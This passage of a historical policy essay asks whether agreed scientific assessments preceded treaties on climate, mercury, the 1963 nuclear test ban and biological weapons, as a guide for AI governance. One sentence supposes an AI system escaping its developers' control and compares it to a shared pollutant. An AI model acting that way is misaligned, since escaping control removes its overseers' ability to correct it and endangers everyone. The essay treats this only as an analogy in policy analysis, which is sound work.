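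Diplomats fight over these lines because, as Hughes (2024) explains in *The Politics of Approval*, the summary's sentences are reused in ministers' speeches, the media and the climate negotiations. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, a news report from the Third World Network, describes how approving a 35-page summary on climate impacts took from 14 to 27 February 2022. Delegates from developed and developing countries argued at length over "losses and damages", among other things. In October 2018 the panel spent a week on the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming. Bose and Raman (2018), in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*, list long arguments over equity and over how to describe gaps in knowledge. The Third World Network reported that the United States refused to endorse the findings even though the panel adopted them. Approval evidently shows that no government blocked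 the text, but not that every government believes it.

Still, in the pollutant example, a minister whose own delegate has approved the sentence "*p* is above 0.3" will find it awkward to argue for 0.1. Pouget and colleagues want the UN to use a similar method for AI because they think writing a report together has political value whatever the report contains. They acknowledge that an IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years and that critics have accused the panel of being too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of compromise.

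They think a single process of this kind would be too slow for AI. The field changes quickly, researchers publish much of the best work outside peer review, and companies keep data on their most capable systems to themselves. So they recommend two reports. The UN would publish one every few years, with governments deeply involved, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems. None of the three hosts they considered for the annual report met all their criteria. The network of national AI safety institutes had too few members, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did not include China, and the International Science Council would probably need outside money.

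They only partly acknowledge a tension in this plan. They say governments act on reports that governments helped to write, yet they would keep governments at a distance from the report they would trust most on the gravest risks. The UN's committee on radiation, their example of lighter government involvement, works partly because its science is fairly stable.

### Mercury, 1956 to 2013

Mercury is a cleaner test than climate because its harm was widely known long before the assessment. In 1956 doctors in the Japanese town of Minamata reported an outbreak of severe nerve damage. The cause turned out to be fish from a bay where a chemical factory discharged mercury compounds. No global treaty followed for 57 years. Governments could regard Minamata as one factory poisoning its neighbours, which is a matter for domestic law.

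In February 2001 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme asked for a global assessment of mercury, and the organisation published it in December 2002. The important finding for diplomats was that mercury released into the air can travel across continents before it settles. It builds up in fish and in the people who eat them, including in the Arctic, which has few mercury sources of its own. No country could fully protect its population by cleaning up its own factories. In February 2003 the council accepted that there was enough evidence of "significant global adverse impacts" to justify international action.

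The council did not agree on a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary partnerships and for six years was among the governments that resisted a binding agreement. In February 2009, a few weeks after Barack Obama took office, the American delegation changed its position and the council decided to negotiate. Talks began in June 2010, governments settled the text in January 2013, and they signed the Minamata Convention on Mercury that October. It entered into force in August 2017.

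The assessment probably explains why mercury became a subject for a treaty at all, and an American election explains much of the timing. Without evidence that mercury travels long distances, distant governments would have had little reason to care about each other's emissions, and even the disaster at Minamata had not given them one. The evidence was much the same in 2009 as in 2003, but the American president had changed. Mercury was also relatively easy to give up, since substitutes existed for many of its uses.

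### What an assessment has to pin down

An agreed report does not automatically make governments cooperate, and the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested which kinds of knowledge lead them to. They start from a theory about catastrophes that begin at a threshold, such as a level of greenhouse gas beyond which an ice sheet collapses. If every country knows where the threshold is and the loss is large, each has a strong reason to do its share as long as the others do theirs. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

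For the experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that could not be spent. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

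With a threshold of 150, the best plan was for each player to spend €6 on 15 chips. Everyone would then leave with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, then bought their chips in a single round.

Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range centered on 150, and a computer picked the threshold from it at random after the players had contributed their chips. Economic theory predicts that cooperation fails when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses the €0.05 it would have paid, a net gain of €0.95. If the group was aiming for the top of the range, the missing chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. When the range is 10 chips wide, that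 costs the player €1.50 on average, so holding back does not pay. When it is 20 wide, the average cost is only €0.75, which is less than the player gains by holding back.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

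The change occurred at the dividing line the theory had predicted. In the 145–155 condition, the six groups that did not reach complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Beyond the dividing line, only one of thirty groups reduced its risk at all, by 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. If that holds for governments, an assessment helps most by narrowing down where the danger begins, and agreement on exactly how bad it would be matters less. Agreement alone would also not be enough. All the players in the 100–200 groups had the same information and no reason to doubt it. If a panel agreed on an assessment that accurately reported a very wide range, its readers might cooperate no better than those groups did.

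The game leaves out much of what governments do. Students played once, for small sums, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg think that where uncertainty stays large, countries need some other means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

In a later experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120 between them, and the rest knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. To represent new science, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received better information after five rounds, which placed the target between $84 and $156 or between $108 and $132.

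With a target of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the target would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. The vaguer warning raised success to only 40% and the more precise one to 70%, though with ten groups in each condition the latter increase was not statistically significant. The precise warning did significantly increase what groups paid in during the second half, so an assessment that appears after talks have begun may still help if it is precise. But only 20% of the groups with the precise warning paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

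### Consensus without enough action

The assessment-first view holds that an assessment is necessary, not that it is sufficient, so it is compatible with Chesterman's point that climate change has had scientific consensus without enough action. The pollutant example shows why governments can agree on a danger and still not act. If each of the two countries causes half the risk, a country that stops alone gives up 3 and lowers its own expected damage by 5*p*, so stopping alone is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.6. When *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6, both countries want a ban but each would gain by cheating on it, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma again. With ten equal countries, a country that stopped alone would still give up 3 but save only *p*, which is at most 1, so no estimate of the risk would persuade it to stop. An assessment can lead governments to negotiate, but they then face the same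 problems of trust and verification as military rivals.

Climate negotiators also had to choose a threshold that science had not established. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments referred to a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues reply that no such view exists, because scientists agree that there are dangerous thresholds but not on where they lie. They add that countries have pledged less under the Paris Agreement than their common goal requires, as players do in experiments where the threshold is uncertain. But in experiments they review, people still contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so fear of a threshold has probably done some good.

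Supporters of the assessment-first route often cite the ozone layer, but the order of science and politics there is open to dispute. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. A large international assessment followed in early 1986, and the Montreal Protocol imposed binding cuts in September 1987. The assessment came before the cuts, but it did not explain the hole, and the research flights that tied the hole to chlorine were still under way when governments signed the protocol. Governments may have acted on an agreed theory before they had proof of damage, or on alarm at a hole that nobody could yet explain. All Our Yesterdays describes American officials who felt rushed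 by scientists, which suggests that the scientists mattered in either case.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement is partly about the history of weapons treaties. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the 1963 test ban, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. These meetings of scientists from East and West began in 1957, after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell had called for them. If Gardels is right, the weapons treaties were less independent of science than the interest-and-events view implies. But a network of scientists who talk to officials is an epistemic community, and it may never publish an estimate of harm. Each treaty has to be checked separately to see whether a scientific risk assessment preceded it and whether that assessment reached the people who decided.

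People also disagree about whether governments can see AI's danger as they can see a weapon's. A system that escapes its developers' control would be more like a pollutant, since nobody intends the harm and every country might share it. A system that a rival's army uses to find targets is more like a missile. The same technology can be both, and Pouget and colleagues themselves describe AI as harder to measure than the climate and more entangled with national strategic interests. Because AI is hard to measure, there is reason to want an assessment first, but rivalry is also a reason to expect governments to negotiate without one and to distrust any that is produced.

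The last point in dispute is whether governments' agreements on AI so far have followed from scientific work or from incidents, commercial rivalry and changes of leader. Governments can already draw on the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel. Scientists including Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio did not wait for this dispute to be settled before asking states to agree on emergency measures, whatever the timetable for advanced AI turns out to be. Their statement, which Gardels reproduces, also called for more scientific consensus on risks and red lines.

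## The 1963 test ban and the science of fallout

A hydrogen bomb tested in the open air scatters radioactive dust, known as fallout, over people it was not meant to harm. Governments in the 1950s therefore had reason to stop nuclear testing to reduce pollution as well as to slow the arms race. Among the weapons agreements, the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 comes closest to supporting Pouget and colleagues' claim about radiation, because a UN scientific committee had reported on the harm from fallout five years earlier.

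### The Lucky Dragon and the first reports

At the end of February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crewman's death. American military analysts concluded that May that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to life.

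In *Political Fallout*, a history of the controversy, Higuchi argues that a worldwide struggle over how uncertain and how acceptable the risk was turned fallout into an intolerable hazard. He told the magazine Distillations that Castle Bravo made people realise that contamination could reach them through food, water and air. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the test. President Eisenhower was also interested in a halt, out of concern for America's image. In May 1954 he complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

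In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each published a report on radiation. The American geneticists estimated that one roentgen, a unit of radiation exposure, would cause new mutations in about 0.5% of the next generation. By that figure, a fallout dose of 0.1 roentgen would cause about 2,000 harmful mutations among the roughly four million children born in the United States in a year, and 32,000 worldwide. Natural mutations were at least 100 times as common as those from fallout.

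The British report drew on a study of patients who had received X-rays for a disease of the spine. In the highest-dose group, whose bone marrow had absorbed at least 2,750 roentgens, 0.176% developed leukaemia. That dose was more than 27,000 times the fallout dose in the American example, so the study could not show whether fallout caused leukaemia.

Scientists could extend such results to small doses in two ways. They could assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If fallout then gave each of three billion people a hypothetical one-in-a-million chance of leukaemia, about 3,000 people would develop it, and doctors could not tell them apart from other leukaemia patients. Scientists could instead assume that radiation does no damage below some threshold. If the fallout dose were below that threshold, it would cause no cases.

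### The UN committee's report

The UN General Assembly set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955 to collect information on how radiation affects people and their environment (United Nations, *Effects of Atomic Radiation*, 1958). Its scientists came from 15 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and Japan. The committee had no power to make recommendations about nuclear testing. One of its working papers, which the UN circulated in 1958, calculated the effects of fallout both with and without a threshold dose below which radiation causes no harm.

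The committee's report came out in August 1958. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, had warned Washington about the draft in May, in the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. The draft stated that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage, and perhaps damage to the exposed people themselves. On its most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing could cause these numbers of cases a year:

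| Harm | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Bone tumours | 6,000 | 170,000 |
| Major genetic defects | 1,000 | 120,000 |

The estimates were tentative, and the highest figure for genetic defects was 120 times the lowest. The draft also estimated that tests posed only a fraction of the danger from natural sources and medical treatment. But the committee planned to conclude that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health.

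Lodge did not dispute the science, noting that few of the facts were new and that many came from the American academy's report. But he expected a UN report to leave out the academy's qualifications about the security of the West and to attract worldwide attention. He doubted that other countries would accept some radiation for the sake of Western defence. If the government was already moving towards a halt in testing, he advised it to announce this before the report appeared.

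In the pollutant example, a report raises a government's own estimate of the danger. The telegram shows a different mechanism, because Lodge expected the report to change what other people thought of the United States. American support for a test ban had already risen from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957, before UNSCEAR published its first report.

### The Conference of Experts

In December 1957 Eisenhower still refused to stop nuclear testing unless the production of nuclear weapons stopped as well. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes Senate hearings early the next year that made this condition look unreasonable. An Atomic Energy Commission official told senators that policing a production halt would take at least 3,000 inspectors on Soviet territory. Other witnesses thought that 10 to 25 monitoring stations there would be enough for a test ban.

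Government scientists also advised that a ban would benefit the United States militarily. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the country should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon, so a ban would preserve its lead. At the end of that month the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on Washington to respond. Eisenhower, British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to ask a group of scientists how to monitor a ban.

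This Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. It dealt with detection and was not asked how much harm fallout did. The scientists compared sampling the air, listening for sound waves, and recording earth tremors and electromagnetic signals as ways of detecting distant explosions. They agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how the organisation running them would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection.

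On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. Negotiations for a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The experts' report came shortly before the talks, but it covered how to detect violations of a ban.

### How the agreement on detection fell apart

The experts' agreement lasted less than five months. In autumn 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II series of underground explosions. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from the data that small earthquakes were more common, and harder to distinguish from explosions, than the experts had thought. Eisenhower's science advisers announced the main findings on 5 January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused to reopen technical questions and insisted that the experts' report was the only basis for the talks.

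American scientists then found a possible way to cheat. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, argued that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would produce a much weaker tremor. In theory, a 100-kiloton test would look like one of half a kiloton. The method looked impractical, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year for a real chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

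Much of this pessimism arose because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake. According to Jacobson and Stein, American officials had usually assumed that 60 to 100 unidentified Soviet tremors a year would be large enough to qualify for inspection, but the true figure was probably 10 to 15. The officials had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year, which could have exceeded the number of qualifying tremors.

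Correcting the error did not settle the dispute.

| Date | Western proposal, inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

In January 1963 President Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to accept five on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet side would not go above three. The United States later held to seven and the Soviet Union to three. Daley attributes both figures to political judgement.

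Khrushchev had a strategic reason to keep inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Jacobson and Stein estimate that by the end of 1963 the Soviet Union would have about a fifth as many long-range missiles as the United States. This illustrates the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which monitoring reveals too much. Soviet suspicion of spying also had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspection as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

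### Cuba, China and the Moscow talks

Burr and Montford give the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 some credit for the 1963 treaty. They write that the crisis revived public concern about nuclear war and made both governments more interested in a test ban. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy at the end of 1962 accepting the principle of inspection.

But the bargain that the three governments eventually made was available before the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, along with an open-ended halt to underground tests, and the West refused. In July 1962 Brazil's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva suggested concentrating on tests in the air and in space, which he called the most dangerous and the most disturbing in their effect on "mind, body and nerves". On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain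 presented a draft that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and required no international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. After the crisis, two months later, the governments went back to arguing about inspections, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations with Moscow in a speech at American University in Washington. He promised that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries refrained, and announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Khrushchev, who had been exchanging secret letters with Kennedy and Macmillan, called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly backed a ban that left out underground tests. When Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British envoys, met him on 15 July, he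 withdrew his offer of inspections and the three settled on a partial ban the same day. The negotiators finished the text by 25 July.

China probably had more to do with this change than Cuba, and it comes up far more often in the 1963 documents that Burr and Montford describe. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing. He also told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might act jointly against the Chinese programme, an idea that Khrushchev ignored. But Khrushchev was quarrelling bitterly with Beijing, and Harriman thought he wanted to use the treaty to make China look like the only country refusing to cooperate. Just before the signing, the CIA briefed American military chiefs on Khrushchev's likely motives, listing the spread of nuclear weapons, the quarrel with China, and a relaxation of tension in Europe that could allow defence cuts. The summary does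 not include fallout among these motives.

Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that American officials worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in their internal discussions of a test ban from the 1950s on. This concern affected the treaty's exit clause. The Americans, thinking of China, wanted a right to withdraw if another country tested. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected to any mention of nuclear explosions, so the parties chose the phrase "extraordinary events", which negotiators used again in the ABM Treaty.

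The crisis may still have made both leaders more willing to take political risks, which diplomatic cables might not record. That is a reasonable explanation for why they kept writing to each other when their negotiators were stuck, but it explains much less about what they agreed to.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

The immediate reason was verification. A partial ban needed no inspectors, because each country could detect tests in the three environments from outside with its own instruments. Both governments could also keep developing weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, pointed out in 1962 that under a partial ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing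 and better monitoring. The Senate then approved it 80 to 19.

The exemption for underground tests is compatible with either motive. Tests deep underground release little fallout, so a government that cared only about pollution could have exempted them. A government that cared about the arms race might have exempted them because it could not police them. The earlier proposals are better evidence of motive. All three governments had spent years seeking a complete ban, although they did not need one to stop fallout. Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the Soviet Union turned it down in favour of a comprehensive one. If fallout had been the overriding concern on both sides, they could have ended most of it four years earlier.

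The idea even appealed to people who wanted to keep testing. In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests while continuing underground ones. He had seen that a government could deal with the complaint about fallout and still develop new weapons. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought abandoning a complete ban would do too much political damage.

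The treaty was also meant to limit fallout. It bans underground explosions whose debris crosses a border, a rule that a treaty written only to manage the arms race would not have needed. Its preamble also lists an end to radioactive contamination among the parties' aims. The arms race continued through underground testing, so the treaty's clearest results came from its fallout rules.

### The four questions

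UNSCEAR's 1958 report on the harm from fallout comes close to a full consensus assessment. Governments asked for it, and scientists from both sides of the Cold War wrote it. They said openly that the damage from low doses of radiation was uncertain, and they gave a range for it.

It came before the formal talks but after several governments had taken positions. Nehru had called for a halt in 1954, and the Soviet Union had proposed a test ban in 1955. The American position was still changing in 1958, and the two 1956 reports had come out before it changed. If national reports count as assessments, the sequence in the United States fits the assessment-first route fairly well.

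It is harder to show that the decision-makers used the report. Lodge took it seriously as a source of political pressure. In the meetings that Burr and Montford summarise, officials mostly discussed detection, Soviet intentions, weapons development and world opinion. This is weak evidence that they ignored the health estimates, because Burr and Montford chose documents to illustrate the negotiations. By contrast, Eisenhower made his offer of August 1958 a day after the detection report, and American officials discussed that report constantly in the following months.

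Before the treaty, governments agreed that fallout did some harm, but not on how much. Their behaviour suggests that they thought the harm was tolerable. In 1961 and 1962, well after UNSCEAR had reported, the United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

### How historians weigh the causes

Higuchi gives the science of fallout the largest role. In his account, the debate over radioactive contamination changed a test ban from an arms control measure into a check on both the arms race and pollution. Supporters can point out that experts became more cautious about low doses of radiation after 1956, which made it harder for Eisenhower to defend tests in the air. Scientists outside the Anglo-American establishment, including Soviet ones, helped bring about that change. There is good evidence for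 Higuchi's claim, which is about what kind of ban became politically possible.

Burr and Montford also see the treaty as a response to fallout and call it a public health success, but they put more weight on the spread of nuclear weapons, China and the failure to agree on inspection. They think the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, similarly thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race, though he credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Public protest matters in all of these accounts because it brought scientific findings into politics, and without it Lodge would have had little to fear from a UN report.

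These explanations are compatible if each answers a different question. Research and protest about fallout created much of the pressure to stop testing in the air. Strategic calculation explains why the governments would not accept a wider ban, and the change in relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing best explains why they signed in 1963.

France provides the strongest evidence that the assessment was not decisive. Its scientists sat on the UN committee, but President de Gaulle refused to sign the treaty and turned down Kennedy's offer to discuss alternatives to French atmospheric tests, because he would not accept limits on how France used its weapons. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China, which was not on the committee, held 23 between 1964 and 1980. The National Security Archive (2013) has published documents on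 an American programme to collect data from the French tests. State Department officials objected that collecting the data amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, overruled them.

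## The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, rather than just their use, testing or number. As with the 1963 test ban, a UN group of scientists reported on the harm before governments agreed on a text. But fallout had got into people's food in peacetime, while germ weapons sat in storage. Few members of Congress knew much about them. Americans began to ask questions after a series of accidents and scandals, nearly all involving nerve gas.

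### The scandals and the review

On 13 March 1968 a military aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX in a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep outside the test area fell ill or died. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007) lists what followed. In February 1969 Congressman Richard McCarthy saw an NBC television report on chemical weapons and began to press the government for answers. In May the Army postponed a plan to carry 27,000 tons of poison gas to the East Coast and dump it at sea. In July the press reported that leaking nerve gas had injured 24 Americans at a base on Okinawa. In August the Senate voted 91 to 0 for controls on testing, transporting and storing chemical and biological weapons.

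On 30 April, Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, wrote to Kissinger that the administration would be "under increasing fire" and asked for an early review by the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior officials on foreign and defence policy. Kissinger agreed, and told Nixon that a study was needed because policy was uncertain and public concern was growing.

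Kissinger (1969) ordered the review on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. He asked officials to examine the threat, the weapons' military utility, plans for using them, research, non-lethal agents such as tear gas, costs, the law, relations with allies, public affairs and the American position on arms control. He did not ask how many people an attack would kill, although officials could have covered this under the heading on the threat.

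The United States gave up biological weapons that November but kept a chemical arsenal. Gas had caused nearly all of the scandals, so they explain why the government reviewed its policy much better than they explain what it decided.

### Two Pentagon papers and a panel of scientists

The Defense Department missed Kissinger's September deadline. According to the State Department's collection of official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Morton Halperin of Kissinger's staff told him about the delay and sent his own five-page overview of the subject. Halperin had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling eight years earlier.

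At the Pentagon, Laird's civilian analysts and the staff of the Joint Chiefs wrote separate papers on the value of germ weapons. The civilians saw almost no military use for the weapons, while the officers wanted to keep the option of using them. In a summary that the National Security Council staff prepared for a meeting on 30 October, someone corrected the claim that all other agencies supported giving up offensive work by writing in "except JCS", meaning the Joint Chiefs.

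A panel of Nixon's science advisers also reported, advising the government to end its offensive programme and destroy its stocks. Its chairman, Ivan Bennett, a medical director at New York University, had just served on the UN's expert group on the same weapons. The panel warned that living germs might spread beyond the target, settle in wild animals and leave a region with a disease it had not had before. It also considered germs unreliable as weapons because they take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and lose strength in storage.

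Kissinger's officials made much more use of scientists' advice on the military usefulness of germ weapons than of their advice on harm, so the advice on usefulness had the more visible influence on the American decision. The officials' summary describes the weapons as "relatively uncontrollable", but in weighing them, the officials listed this as a military defect alongside unreliability and delay. They had no separate heading for the harm an epidemic would do to its victims.

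### The decision

According to a list of decisions from the October meeting, published by the Nixon Library (2019), officials told the drafters to divide eleven issues among biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but not ratified. The officials also told the drafters to add the British draft treaty as a separate issue. The revised report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), was 51 pages long.

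On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon his recommendations for the next day's National Security Council meeting. The Council's *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), a draft that appears to date from the same day, already committed the government to support efforts to limit biological programmes to defensive research. According to the State Department's summary, the meeting on 18 November focused on chemical weapons, with some discussion of tear gas and herbicides. This suggests that the biological question was nearly settled before the meeting, though the Joint Chiefs had not agreed by October.

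Nixon announced the result on 25 November. The United States renounced all biological warfare, limited its research to defence, and supported the aims of the British draft. It also renounced the first use of incapacitating chemicals, and Nixon promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Over the next three years the government destroyed its biological stockpile.

### The reasons in the record

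The staff summary of October 1969 gives the clearest view of the calculation. It compared four policies for biological weapons.

| Policy | Staff's judgement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Unacceptable political costs and no offsetting military advantage | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only incapacitating agents | High political costs, with an advantage only in wars against poorly defended countries | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
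| Research both attack and defence | High political costs and doubtful usefulness | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research defence only | No military need for more, and the only policy compatible with the British draft | All other agencies |

Much of this argument depended on nuclear weapons. The staff thought that germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They would also be a poor way to retaliate, because a government would need time to detect an attack, prepare a response and wait for the enemy to fall ill. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying, more bluntly, that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

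Chemical weapons seemed better suited to the battlefield because they act within minutes, and an army that answered gas with gas would force its enemy into the same masks and heavy clothing. The staff thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe. Laird's office wanted to keep a chemical deterrent, which was easier to defend once the United States had given up biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's decisions into effect, ordered officials to stop using the phrase "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to two separate programmes. Laird had asked for this in August because he thought that the joint term put his department more on the defensive than necessary.

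Another reason was to discourage weaker states from acquiring a cheap weapon. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads has little to gain from a weapon that would let a poor country threaten its cities. This reason barely appears in the staff summary. The staff noted that the agents were inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could make them, but it was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson who drew a conclusion about proliferation. In August 1969 he visited Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser. Zuckerman reported that Meselson thought the overriding interest was to stop these weapons spreading and to get an effective ban, and that he agreed with him.

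The staff saw political drawbacks in every policy that kept an offensive programme. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty during the autumn debates if Washington had no position. Nixon described his announcement as an "initiative toward peace". Giving up a weapon that his staff considered nearly useless let him earn some goodwill with little sacrifice, at a time when he cared more about the strategic arms talks with Moscow.

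### A useless weapon that worked

The argument that biological weapons had little utility was weaker than it sounded. The same staff summary describes biological agents as so toxic that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. During the 1960s the military tested them in secret trials over the Pacific, in which aircraft released germs upwind of barges carrying monkeys. The trials showed that the agents could cause mass casualties over a very large area. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, notes that Nixon ended the programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of effort.

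Both judgements can be right, because usefulness depends on who holds the weapon. For the United States, a weapon that killed a city's people slowly and unpredictably added nothing to nuclear weapons that killed them at once. A government without nuclear weapons might draw the opposite conclusion from the same trials, and so might a nuclear-armed one whose planners wanted a weapon to use after a nuclear exchange. The American staff considered this last possibility and called it "credible but tenuous".

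In his public explanation, Nixon said that biological weapons could produce global epidemics and "impair the health of future generations". Listeners would have concluded that the government had weighed the danger to humanity, whereas the declassified summary shows that officials mainly weighed military advantage and political drawbacks. These reasons are compatible, and Nixon may have held both. But the trial results would not have helped his public argument, since they suggested that the weapons were more predictable than he implied.

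Toxins help to tell the motives apart. They are poisons made by living things, such as the bacteria that cause botulism, but they are not alive, so they cannot multiply or start an epidemic by passing from person to person. Within weeks of the announcement, officials were disputing whether toxins were chemical or biological, and the dispute reached the *New York Times*. If the danger of epidemics had been the reason for the ban, toxins could have stayed with the chemical weapons, and if military utility had been the only concern, there was a better case for keeping toxins than germs because toxins act faster.

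On 14 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well, including any that chemists could make without bacteria. He probably did this to make his renunciation of biological weapons credible. A factory that grew bacteria to make toxins would look much like one that grew them to make weapons, and other governments could not have told them apart.

### What the UN experts concluded

In December 1968 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general, U Thant, for a report on chemical and biological weapons, and he appointed 14 experts to prepare it. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) lists one expert each from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, Ethiopia, Sweden, the Netherlands, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Half of them worked for or advised defence ministries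 or military laboratories, but all served in a personal capacity. They met for three sessions between January and June 1969 and agreed unanimously.

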